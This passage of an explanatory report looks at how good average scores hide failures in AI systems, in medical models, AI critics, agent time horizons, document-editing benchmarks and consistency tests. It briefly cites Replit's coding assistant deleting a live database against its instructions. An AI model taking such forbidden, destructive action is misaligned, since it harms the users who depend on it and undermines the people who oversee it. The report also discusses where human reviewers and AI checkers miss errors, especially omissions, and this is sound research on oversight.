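People check work less well when they have too little time. Naito cites a study of patent examiners who had fewer hours per application after they were promoted. They searched less, granted more patents, and granted weaker ones.

Extra time might not fix the problem. In Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, more checking helped because the reviewer could look up the true value of each figure. It caught 32% of the faulty briefs with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine, enough to check every figure. Few hard cases come with such a list of things to check. The students who judged programs for Wen and colleagues put in slightly more effort on the trained model's work and still made more mistakes.

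### Can AI critics find what people miss?

An AI critic is a model that looks for faults in another model's output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained one called CriticGPT at OpenAI (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared CriticGPT with other contractors who reviewed the same code. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs.

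The critic also reported more bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone. But the code was short, and the inserted bugs were harder for people to catch than the ones contractors had found in ChatGPT's ordinary work. Both facts limit how far the comparison applies to everyday programming.

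Newer AI critics can find many errors in scientific papers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because they tended to miss different errors. Litvak didn't count false alarms, and using several systems together may produce many. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtlest errors planted in papers on astrophysics and machine learning.

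All seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found the same weakness in AI models that check clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. The models scored a note with an added or altered fact lower than the correct note in 79–94% of pairs, depending on their design. They scored a note with a missing fact lower in only 50–63% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%.

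The model detected omissions better when it first listed every fact in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The more sensitive version of this method flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. People may be able to catch some of the omissions the model misses, since Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors.

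A critic helps only if the person makes a better decision after reading its report. Jain and colleagues tried nine kinds of AI assistance on sentences where the AI had low confidence in its verdict. Most made no clear difference. Showing only search results and quoted evidence raised accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped raters more when the AI was right, but made them less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong. In a later round with more experienced raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy.

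### Testing people and AI together

The detection rate, d, depends on the people, the model, and how the model presents its answers, so it can't be measured by testing the model alone. In *Position*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in July 2025, Haupt and Brynjolfsson argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. For example, many people could do the same coding task with different models, and researchers could compare the results. A buyer choosing between Model A and Model B could give each to a similar group of workers and count the errors left in their work, separately for routine and hard cases.

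Such tests can separate systems that perform about equally well without human help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

Joint tests cost more than running a benchmark, and their results can go out of date as people gain experience, as Jain and colleagues' results did. Planting errors makes the tests cheaper, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. A test in which half the outputs are wrong is likely to overestimate how well people will spot errors when they are rare.

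Keeping the model's own errors at their usual frequency avoids both problems but takes many more checks. With the worked example's mix of cases, people would have to check 2,500 of Model A's outputs to encounter about 100 errors on hard cases and 45 on routine ones.

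## Where have good averages concealed failure in medicine?

The best documented cases come from medicine, where hospitals record what happened to each patient and specialists can sort the cases into groups afterwards. As early as 1978, Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can look better than it is if researchers try it on too narrow a range of patients. They thought that testing a broader range, and having the results interpreted by people who didn't know the diagnosis, might have prevented the early enthusiasm for two blood tests that later disappointed.

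A medical test's accuracy depends on how many people in the sample are close to the line between having a condition and not having it, because errors cluster among them. Doctors call this spectrum bias, or the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) illustrates it with an imaginary pregnancy test. The test would do well at an antenatal clinic, because most of the women there are either plainly pregnant or are friends and relatives who probably aren't. It would make more mistakes in the wider community, where some women would be in the first weeks of pregnancy.

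The effect can change what a doctor should do. In another imaginary example from Usher-Smith and colleagues, a family doctor is considering a test for bacterial infection. One study compared infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic. The test detected 97% of the infections and correctly cleared 97% of the uninfected patients. In a second study, of the general population, the figures were 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's own patients with these symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection based on the first study, but only 50% based on the second.

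### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

Studies of medical AI often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions. The study used a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The model's AUC for collapsed lung was 0.87.

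A radiologist then reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and the team measured the model's performance on each group.

| Collapsed lungs | Share of positive cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
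|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

(Positive predictive value is the share of the model's positive calls that are right.)

A collapsed lung can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated. The model did best on patients whose doctors had already made the diagnosis and worst on those who still needed one. It had probably learned to use the chest drain, which is a treatment for a collapsed lung, as a sign of the disease.

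An AUC has hidden weights, just as average accuracy does. If researchers compare both groups with the same disease-free patients, the overall AUC is the average of the two groups' AUCs, weighted by their shares of the positive cases. Patients with drains thus get four fifths of the weight. (The weighted average here would be 0.91, so the published 0.87 probably rests on slightly different labels or images.)

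Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unlabelled subgroups on which the model may perform differently. They found it again in a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. It missed about 12 fractures in all, and about four of those were subtle, so subtle fractures were 6% of the total but roughly a third of the misses. A hurried doctor is also more likely to overlook a subtle fracture than an obvious one, so a second reader would be most useful for these cases. But there were only 38 subtle fractures, so one more miss would have lowered their detection rate by almost three percentage points.

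Poor performance on a subgroup doesn't always matter much. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, another model had an AUC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 on degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this unlikely to harm patients, because the disease is rarely unexpected or urgent. The low score may also partly reflect the original labels, which marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Degenerative disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, while metal implants and other hardware made up only 11% but were the easiest to detect, with an AUC of 0.98.

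### Finding strata that nobody has labelled

The hip fracture result came from labelling strata in advance. A specialist lists the kinds of case that might matter and labels the test set accordingly, which is much less work than labelling the far larger training set. The method misses any important stratum the specialist doesn't think of, and the list can go out of date when a new treatment changes how X-rays look.

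Nobody had thought to list chest drains, and the radiologist found them by auditing the model's errors. An audit takes less work than exhaustive labelling because it starts from those errors, but it depends on someone noticing a pattern. A rare and dangerous kind of case may produce too few errors for anyone to notice one.

A computer can also do the first part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the images in each test set by the features the model had computed, then compared the groups' error rates. For collapsed lung, only 17% of the images in the high-error group had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. Someone looking through the two groups could well have spotted the difference. But in the bone and joint X-rays, the same method hardly separated out degenerative disease, which made up 12% of the high-error group and 8% of the low-error group.

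Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, suggest why this kind of clustering can miss failures. Training pushes a model to ignore differences between images that are irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as those caused by the X-ray machine. If one of those differences causes errors, the model's features may barely reflect it. The researchers instead grouped chest X-rays by their mix of fine and coarse detail. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some comparisons nearly twice as much. However, visible or demographic differences didn't readily explain the results, so a hospital might learn that its model does worse on some patients without learning which ones.

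Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, try to keep the groups understandable. Their method estimates named attributes, such as a patient's age band or the quality of the image, when the hospital's records lack them. It checks these estimates against a small set of images whose true values are known, then looks for attributes on which the model does badly. A clinician can act on "poor image quality" more easily than on "cluster 4". However, someone has to list the attributes first, so the method shares the weakness of labelling in advance. Li and colleagues also examine attributes one at a time, because combinations soon leave too few images in each group.

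### A sepsis alarm and the patients treated late

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems' software holds the medical records of 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The company built a model that rates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis several times an hour, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

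In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis differently, using billing codes, a definition the Michigan team considered imprecise.

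The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis patients (67%). Of those it flagged, 183 (7% of all the sepsis patients) had not received antibiotics in time, and an alert could most plausibly have helped these patients. But to judge how well the model did where doctors needed help, we should compare the 183 with all the sepsis patients who did not receive antibiotics in time. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed did get antibiotics in time. Together, these numbers imply the following.

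| Sepsis patients | Flagged | Missed by the model | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotics in time | 660 | about 1,025 | 39% |
| Antibiotics late | 183 | about 684 | 21% |
| All | 843 | 1,709 | 33% |

The model flagged about a fifth of the sepsis patients who got antibiotics late, and nearly twice that share of those who got them on time. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 38 for every late-treated patient it flagged. Late antibiotics are an imperfect sign that doctors had missed the sepsis, since some doctors may have suspected it but been slow to act.

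Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked at timing more directly in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They tested the model three times on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, each time leaving out more of its later predictions. The strictest test counted only predictions made before the patient met the definition of sepsis and before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

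| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the definition | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians acted | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these stays, so when a warning would have been most useful, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other patient.

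Epic's model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. Researchers call this label leakage. It resembles the chest drain problem, where a trace of treatment also made the disease easier to detect. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had placed a relevant order before the patient met the definition of sepsis. Some of the fall in AUC may instead have occurred because a patient's record holds less information early in a stay.

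Despite the Michigan results, the alerts may have been useful elsewhere. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside evaluations of the first model. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients in which clinicians saw the alerts for 285 patients and the hospital silenced them for the other 313. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner. An alert may prompt doctors to act faster even if it adds little to what they already suspect.

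### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 visits across four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it beat the first version at every site.

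The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. In the cases it caught, the model typically crossed the alert threshold 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. So at these hospitals, the new version had largely fixed the failure that Kamran and colleagues found in the old one. But as of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the old version.

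Three gaps remain. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the study left out 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. And its definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so it excluded patients whose sepsis doctors missed completely and left untreated. An alert for one of these patients would have counted as a false alarm.

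Wong, Currey and colleagues also compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. They found no large differences beyond those associated with each group's rate of sepsis. The kind of hospital seemed to matter more. The AUC was 0.82 and 0.85 at the two sites that treat mainly complicated referrals, and 0.90 and 0.92 at the other two. An audit by demographic group is worth doing, but it wouldn't have revealed the problems with chest drains or doctors' orders.

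Under STARD, a guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy, researchers should report their patients' demographics, how severe the patients' disease was, and how accuracy varied between subgroups, medical centres and the people reading the test, according to Usher-Smith and colleagues. A company selling a tool has no duty to follow this advice to researchers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues want regulators to consider hidden strata too, and point out that a company would need to label only its test set to report results by stratum.

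### Language models as medical advisers

Language models now score so high on traditional tests of medical knowledge that the tests barely distinguish them. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists studies in which models match or outperform clinicians on selected tasks, but adds that most of the studies used simulated cases and that the results don't establish safety in real patient care.

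*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that measures how often a model's advice could seriously harm a patient. Its latest results include models from 2026. The cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists. Because the doctors had sought help with every case, their unaided accuracy is probably low across the whole benchmark.

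The researchers chose 100 cases in ten specialties from 4,356 such questions and changed details to protect the patients' privacy. They had eight language models propose good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, then merged duplicates, which left 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians independently rated each action on a scale from 1 (should not be done, with severe harm if it is) to 9 (should be done, with severe harm if it isn't). An error counted as severe only if all three agreed that it was.

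The main results cover 20 language models and four tools that look up medical literature for clinicians. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and the four clinical tools had the lowest rates. Even the worst system was safer than advising patients to do nothing, which would have been a severe error in 37% of cases.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer had a severe reaction to an infusion of an immunotherapy drug, and her doctor asked whether she could continue. GPT-5.5, which gave one of the better answers, advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with the next infusion, more slowly and with drugs to reduce the reaction.

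Most of the severe errors were harder to see than that one, because more than 80% were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test. A doctor who doesn't already know what the advice should include will see nothing wrong, and Fox and colleagues found that AI checkers often miss omissions too. A benchmark that graded only what a model wrote would miss most of the severe errors in NOHARM.

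The researchers also wrote ten variants of each case, changing details that specialists had confirmed should not affect the advice. Every model did worse on the variants.

The percentages are rates of harm that could occur if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, not rates of actual harm. The automatic grader often counted an action as omitted if the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told. The benchmark's overall score counts moderate errors 8 times and severe errors 24 times as heavily as mild ones. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they gave a stable ranking of the models, not as estimates of how much worse a severe error is for the patient.

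In a randomised study, 101 general physicians each wrote plans for six of the cases. They worked without AI on two, with GPT-5.4 on two, and with any tool they liked on two. Access to AI improved their plans modestly, but the plans still scored below those of the leading models working alone. Some physicians given GPT-5.4 never used it. Those who used it sent an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its good recommendations out of their plans, much as some members of the public ignored correct diagnoses in the Oxford trial. If they had added everything GPT-5.4 suggested to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians and GPT-5.4.

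## How do current language models and agents do on long and difficult work?

Each NOHARM case called for a single piece of advice, but AI agents often work through many steps. They succeed less often as tasks get longer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, the length of task an agent completes with a given probability. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much sooner.

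METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures an agent's time horizon. METR times contractors, who have about five years' experience on average, as they do a set of tasks. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. The agent then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve of its success rate against the time humans took. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

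The curve has two adjustable numbers for each agent, the 50% horizon H and a slope s. For a task that takes a person time t,

odds of success = (H / t)^s

where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A small s means that success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, but also that it rises slowly as they get shorter.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon in March 2026, at 12 hours. Based on the figures in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), its 80% horizon was just over one hour. A user who wanted it to succeed four times in five therefore had to give it tasks about a tenth as long. Its success rate at other task lengths can be estimated by fitting a logistic curve in the natural log of task length to these two horizons, which gives a slope of about 0.6.

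| Chance of success | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | just over 1 hour |
| 90% | about a quarter of an hour |
| 99% | less than half a minute |

The last two rows are extrapolated from the curve, not measured. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

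GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success wasn't 50% on every task near that length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group, and the horizon doesn't show which tasks are in it.

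The 50% horizon can even fall when an agent does better. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed tasks that should have been very easy, and METR recalculated the model's horizons as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve, which raised the estimated success rates on long tasks.

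### The newest horizons

By November 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They estimate that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons were the same as for Claude Opus 4.6, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% would have a horizon of about two and a half hours at 80%. This is a rough estimate, but it has some support because METR has found similar trends at the two success rates.

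The growth rate of time horizons is better supported than the horizons themselves. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's earlier set take people eight hours or more (METR, *Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. The new set has longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to include the uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

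A few tasks can also change a time horizon estimate substantially. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, mostly because the model had done very well on a few public machine learning tasks.

The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) allowed the relationship between the two to curve instead of assuming a straight line, and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

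### Damage that builds up over many edits

METR scores each attempt as a success or a failure. Someone who has an AI edit a long document also needs to know whether it damaged the parts it was supposed to preserve. Laban and colleagues built the DELEGATE-52 benchmark to measure this, using 310 sets of real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation.

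Checking a complicated edit normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and writing one takes an expert's time. Laban and colleagues avoided this by choosing edits that can be reversed. In one example, the model splits a non-profit's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it merges those files back into one list in date order. A perfect model would restore the original accounts, so any difference is damage caused by the edits.

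The researchers chained ten of these round trips together, for a total of 20 edits. For each domain, they wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with those of the original. In a recipe, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while rewriting 200 g as 0.2 kg does not change it. General-purpose similarity measures did badly at this. Even GPT-5.4's ratings explained no more than a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

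The table shows how much of the original content six of the 19 models preserved. The last column counts runs with at least one critical failure, meaning a round trip that lowered the score by 10 points or more.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
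| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The best three models lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average loss across all 19 was about half. A short test would have missed some differences between the models. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits, but Kimi K2.5 finished nearly 16 points ahead.

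Most models completed some round trips almost perfectly, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These critical failures caused about 80% of the total damage. Stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but their critical failures came later and less often.

This pattern makes checking difficult. Of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, 14% had a critical failure within the first two edits and 50% had one within 20. Someone who checked only the first few edits would miss most of the critical failures. As models improve, critical failures become rarer, which may make people less likely to spot them.

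The kind of damage also changed, as weaker models mostly deleted content while the strongest mostly altered it. People may notice that half a file is missing more easily than they notice one wrong amount in it, although Laban and colleagues didn't test this. AI checkers might catch the strongest models' errors more easily, since Fox and colleagues found them much better at detecting altered facts than missing ones.

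More content was lost from longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of a document of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 59.9% of one with 10,000 tokens. Irrelevant files also lowered scores. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5% to 77.8%, although the difference after two edits was less than half a point. In a run of 100 edits, GPT-5.4 ended at 58.7% and was still losing content.

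The 25% figure does not predict results in ordinary office work. Nobody checked or corrected anything between edits, and half of the edits were reversals that a user would seldom request. The score combines the damage from an edit with the damage from its reversal, so one edit presumably does less harm than one round trip. The researchers also chose demanding edits, leaving out jobs that a short program could do, such as sorting a spreadsheet.

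In the main experiment, the models also had no tools and had to write out whole files again. When Laban and colleagues gave four of them tools for reading files, writing files and running code, their final scores were an average of six points lower than without tools, and GPT-5.4's was three points lower. The researchers used a basic set-up, though, and say more sophisticated agents might do better. A commercial product that changes only the relevant lines could cause far less damage.

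### Programming compared with other work

An average over the 52 domains also hides wide differences between them. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a domain if it preserves at least 98% of the content after 20 edits. Python programming was the only domain where most models met this standard, with 17 of the 19 doing so. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in just 11 domains. In more than 80% of combinations of model and domain, the model lost at least a fifth of the content. Models did better on highly structured and repetitive documents, and worse on fiction, recipes and company earnings statements.

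Benchmarks for agents focus heavily on programming, as Wang and colleagues found, so they mostly test models on the work they do most reliably. Models are probably strong at programming partly because of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works well when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

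METR's November tests included a few tasks that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use, but the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

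*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR's horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon on this internal work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

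Those longer estimates are also uncertain, because Naam derived them from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index. With the rougher figure of two and a half hours calculated above, the ratios would be about 9 and 17. Part of the remaining gap could come from how human time is measured. METR's contractors start without any knowledge of the project. An employee who knows it well would need less time, so the same task counts as shorter inside a company. But OpenAI has said that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on METR's original tasks, so the way time is measured is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

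### Right once and right every time

A model can also get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times.

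The researchers used these answers to estimate how likely a model is to be right on all four tries at a single question, and how likely it is to be right on all four tries at each of the four questions in a family, which makes 16 right answers. The table also shows how often a model would get all 16 right if its errors occurred at random.

| Model | One try | All 4 tries at a question | All 16 tries in a family | All 16, if errors were random |
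|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |

The top five models were right 96% to 98% of the time on one try, but got a whole family right only 86% of the time. The one-try figure matters when a person asks a single question and will read the answer. For an automated process where one wrong step spoils the result, the family figure is closer to what matters.

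Small differences between models on one try became large over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Some of Claude Opus 5.5's failures were refusals to answer, and without them its family score would have been 67.4%.

All the models did much better than they would have with random errors, which means each tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. GPT-6.2 Astra is an extreme case. It was right on 97.8% of single tries and 97.9% when the best of four tries counted, so asking it again would almost never fix a wrong answer. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

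The questions a model would fail were hard to predict. A model that failed one question in a family was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the others. Different models, however, often failed the same question. In one family of four spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same puzzle. The models gave 78 wrong answers out of 108 on that puzzle and only 11 on the other three combined. A second model would therefore have been a poor check on the first.

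Errors of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. At high reasoning effort, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 97.5% of the families on mathematics and procedures, but in only 69.9% of those on vision. Longer reasoning helped much less on vision, where the score at low effort was already 66.8%, than on mathematics and procedures, where it was 55.1%.

These percentages would be higher for ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. They also don't prove that the models are less consistent than people, because nobody tested whether a person could get 16 right in a row. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, slightly below the one-try score of every model in the table. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row only about 21% of the time.

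### Accuracy and reliability

Suppose one agent succeeds at every task nine times out of ten, while another always succeeds at 90% of the tasks and always fails at the remaining 10%. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but they would be very different to work with. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures that capture such differences. One of them, outcome consistency, is the mean over all tasks of

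(2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on a task. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if every attempt is a coin toss. The erratic agent scores 0.64 and the consistent one scores 1.

The consistent agent is easier to use safely if people can find out which tasks it fails, because they can do those themselves. Its perfect consistency helps little if nobody knows which tasks those are, or if they are the ones people most need done. Outcome consistency is therefore most useful alongside a breakdown by stratum.

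Other measures cover robustness, such as how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when someone rewords the instructions or a tool stops responding, and predictability, which is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of that average because an agent that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the other 1% would still score well. One of their examples of a real failure is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

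One study used two benchmarks to measure the accuracy and reliability of 15 models released over two years. Accuracy rose considerably over that time, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

The newer agents may still have failed less often than the old ones, because the measures are meant to be independent of accuracy. Progress can even lower outcome consistency for a while. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 50%, its consistency score would drop from 0.64 to 0, and it would return to 0.64 only when the success rate reached 90%. Agents should be least consistent when they are just becoming able to do a kind of work, which is also when people are likely to start handing it over.

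### How quickly the gaps are closing

Some of these results are already old for such a fast-moving field. The newest models in DELEGATE-52 date from about March 2026. GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5% of the content after 20 edits, while a version of GPT-4o released 16 months earlier preserved 14.7%. Another improvement half as large would remove most of the remaining damage.

Consistency has improved too. Claude Fable 5.2 got all 16 answers right in 73.7% of the families in Humanity's First Exam, up from 49.7% for its predecessor, Claude Fable 5.1. Accuracy on a single try rose by less than eight points between the two models. The gain in consistency looks more encouraging than the small gains Rabanser and colleagues found, but the share of families with all 16 answers right rises whenever accuracy does, and most of the models in the exam came out after July 2026.

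Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is now "borderline above the bar" on METR's task of designing useful tests, although the staff still couldn't use its designs. A year earlier, every model was "clearly below the bar". METR has too few tasks of this kind to predict how fast models will improve on them.

For checkable tasks, METR's formula allows a rough forecast. If the curve keeps the shape it has for Claude Opus 4.6, an agent would need a 50% horizon of more than 2,000 hours to succeed at 99% of one-hour tasks. Reaching that from 27 hours would take between six and seven doublings, or about two years at the current pace. METR also obtained a steeper curve by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, and on that curve agents would reach 99% on one-hour tasks in less than a year. The two curves give similar 50% horizons, 12 and 9 hours, so the 50% horizon is a poor guide to when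 agents will be dependable on shorter work.

Models may take longer to become capable of work inside companies. According to Naam, OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own employees' tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. If that continues, models will keep improving on both METR's tasks and company work, but the gap between the two will widen.

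## What makes a case difficult, and for whom?
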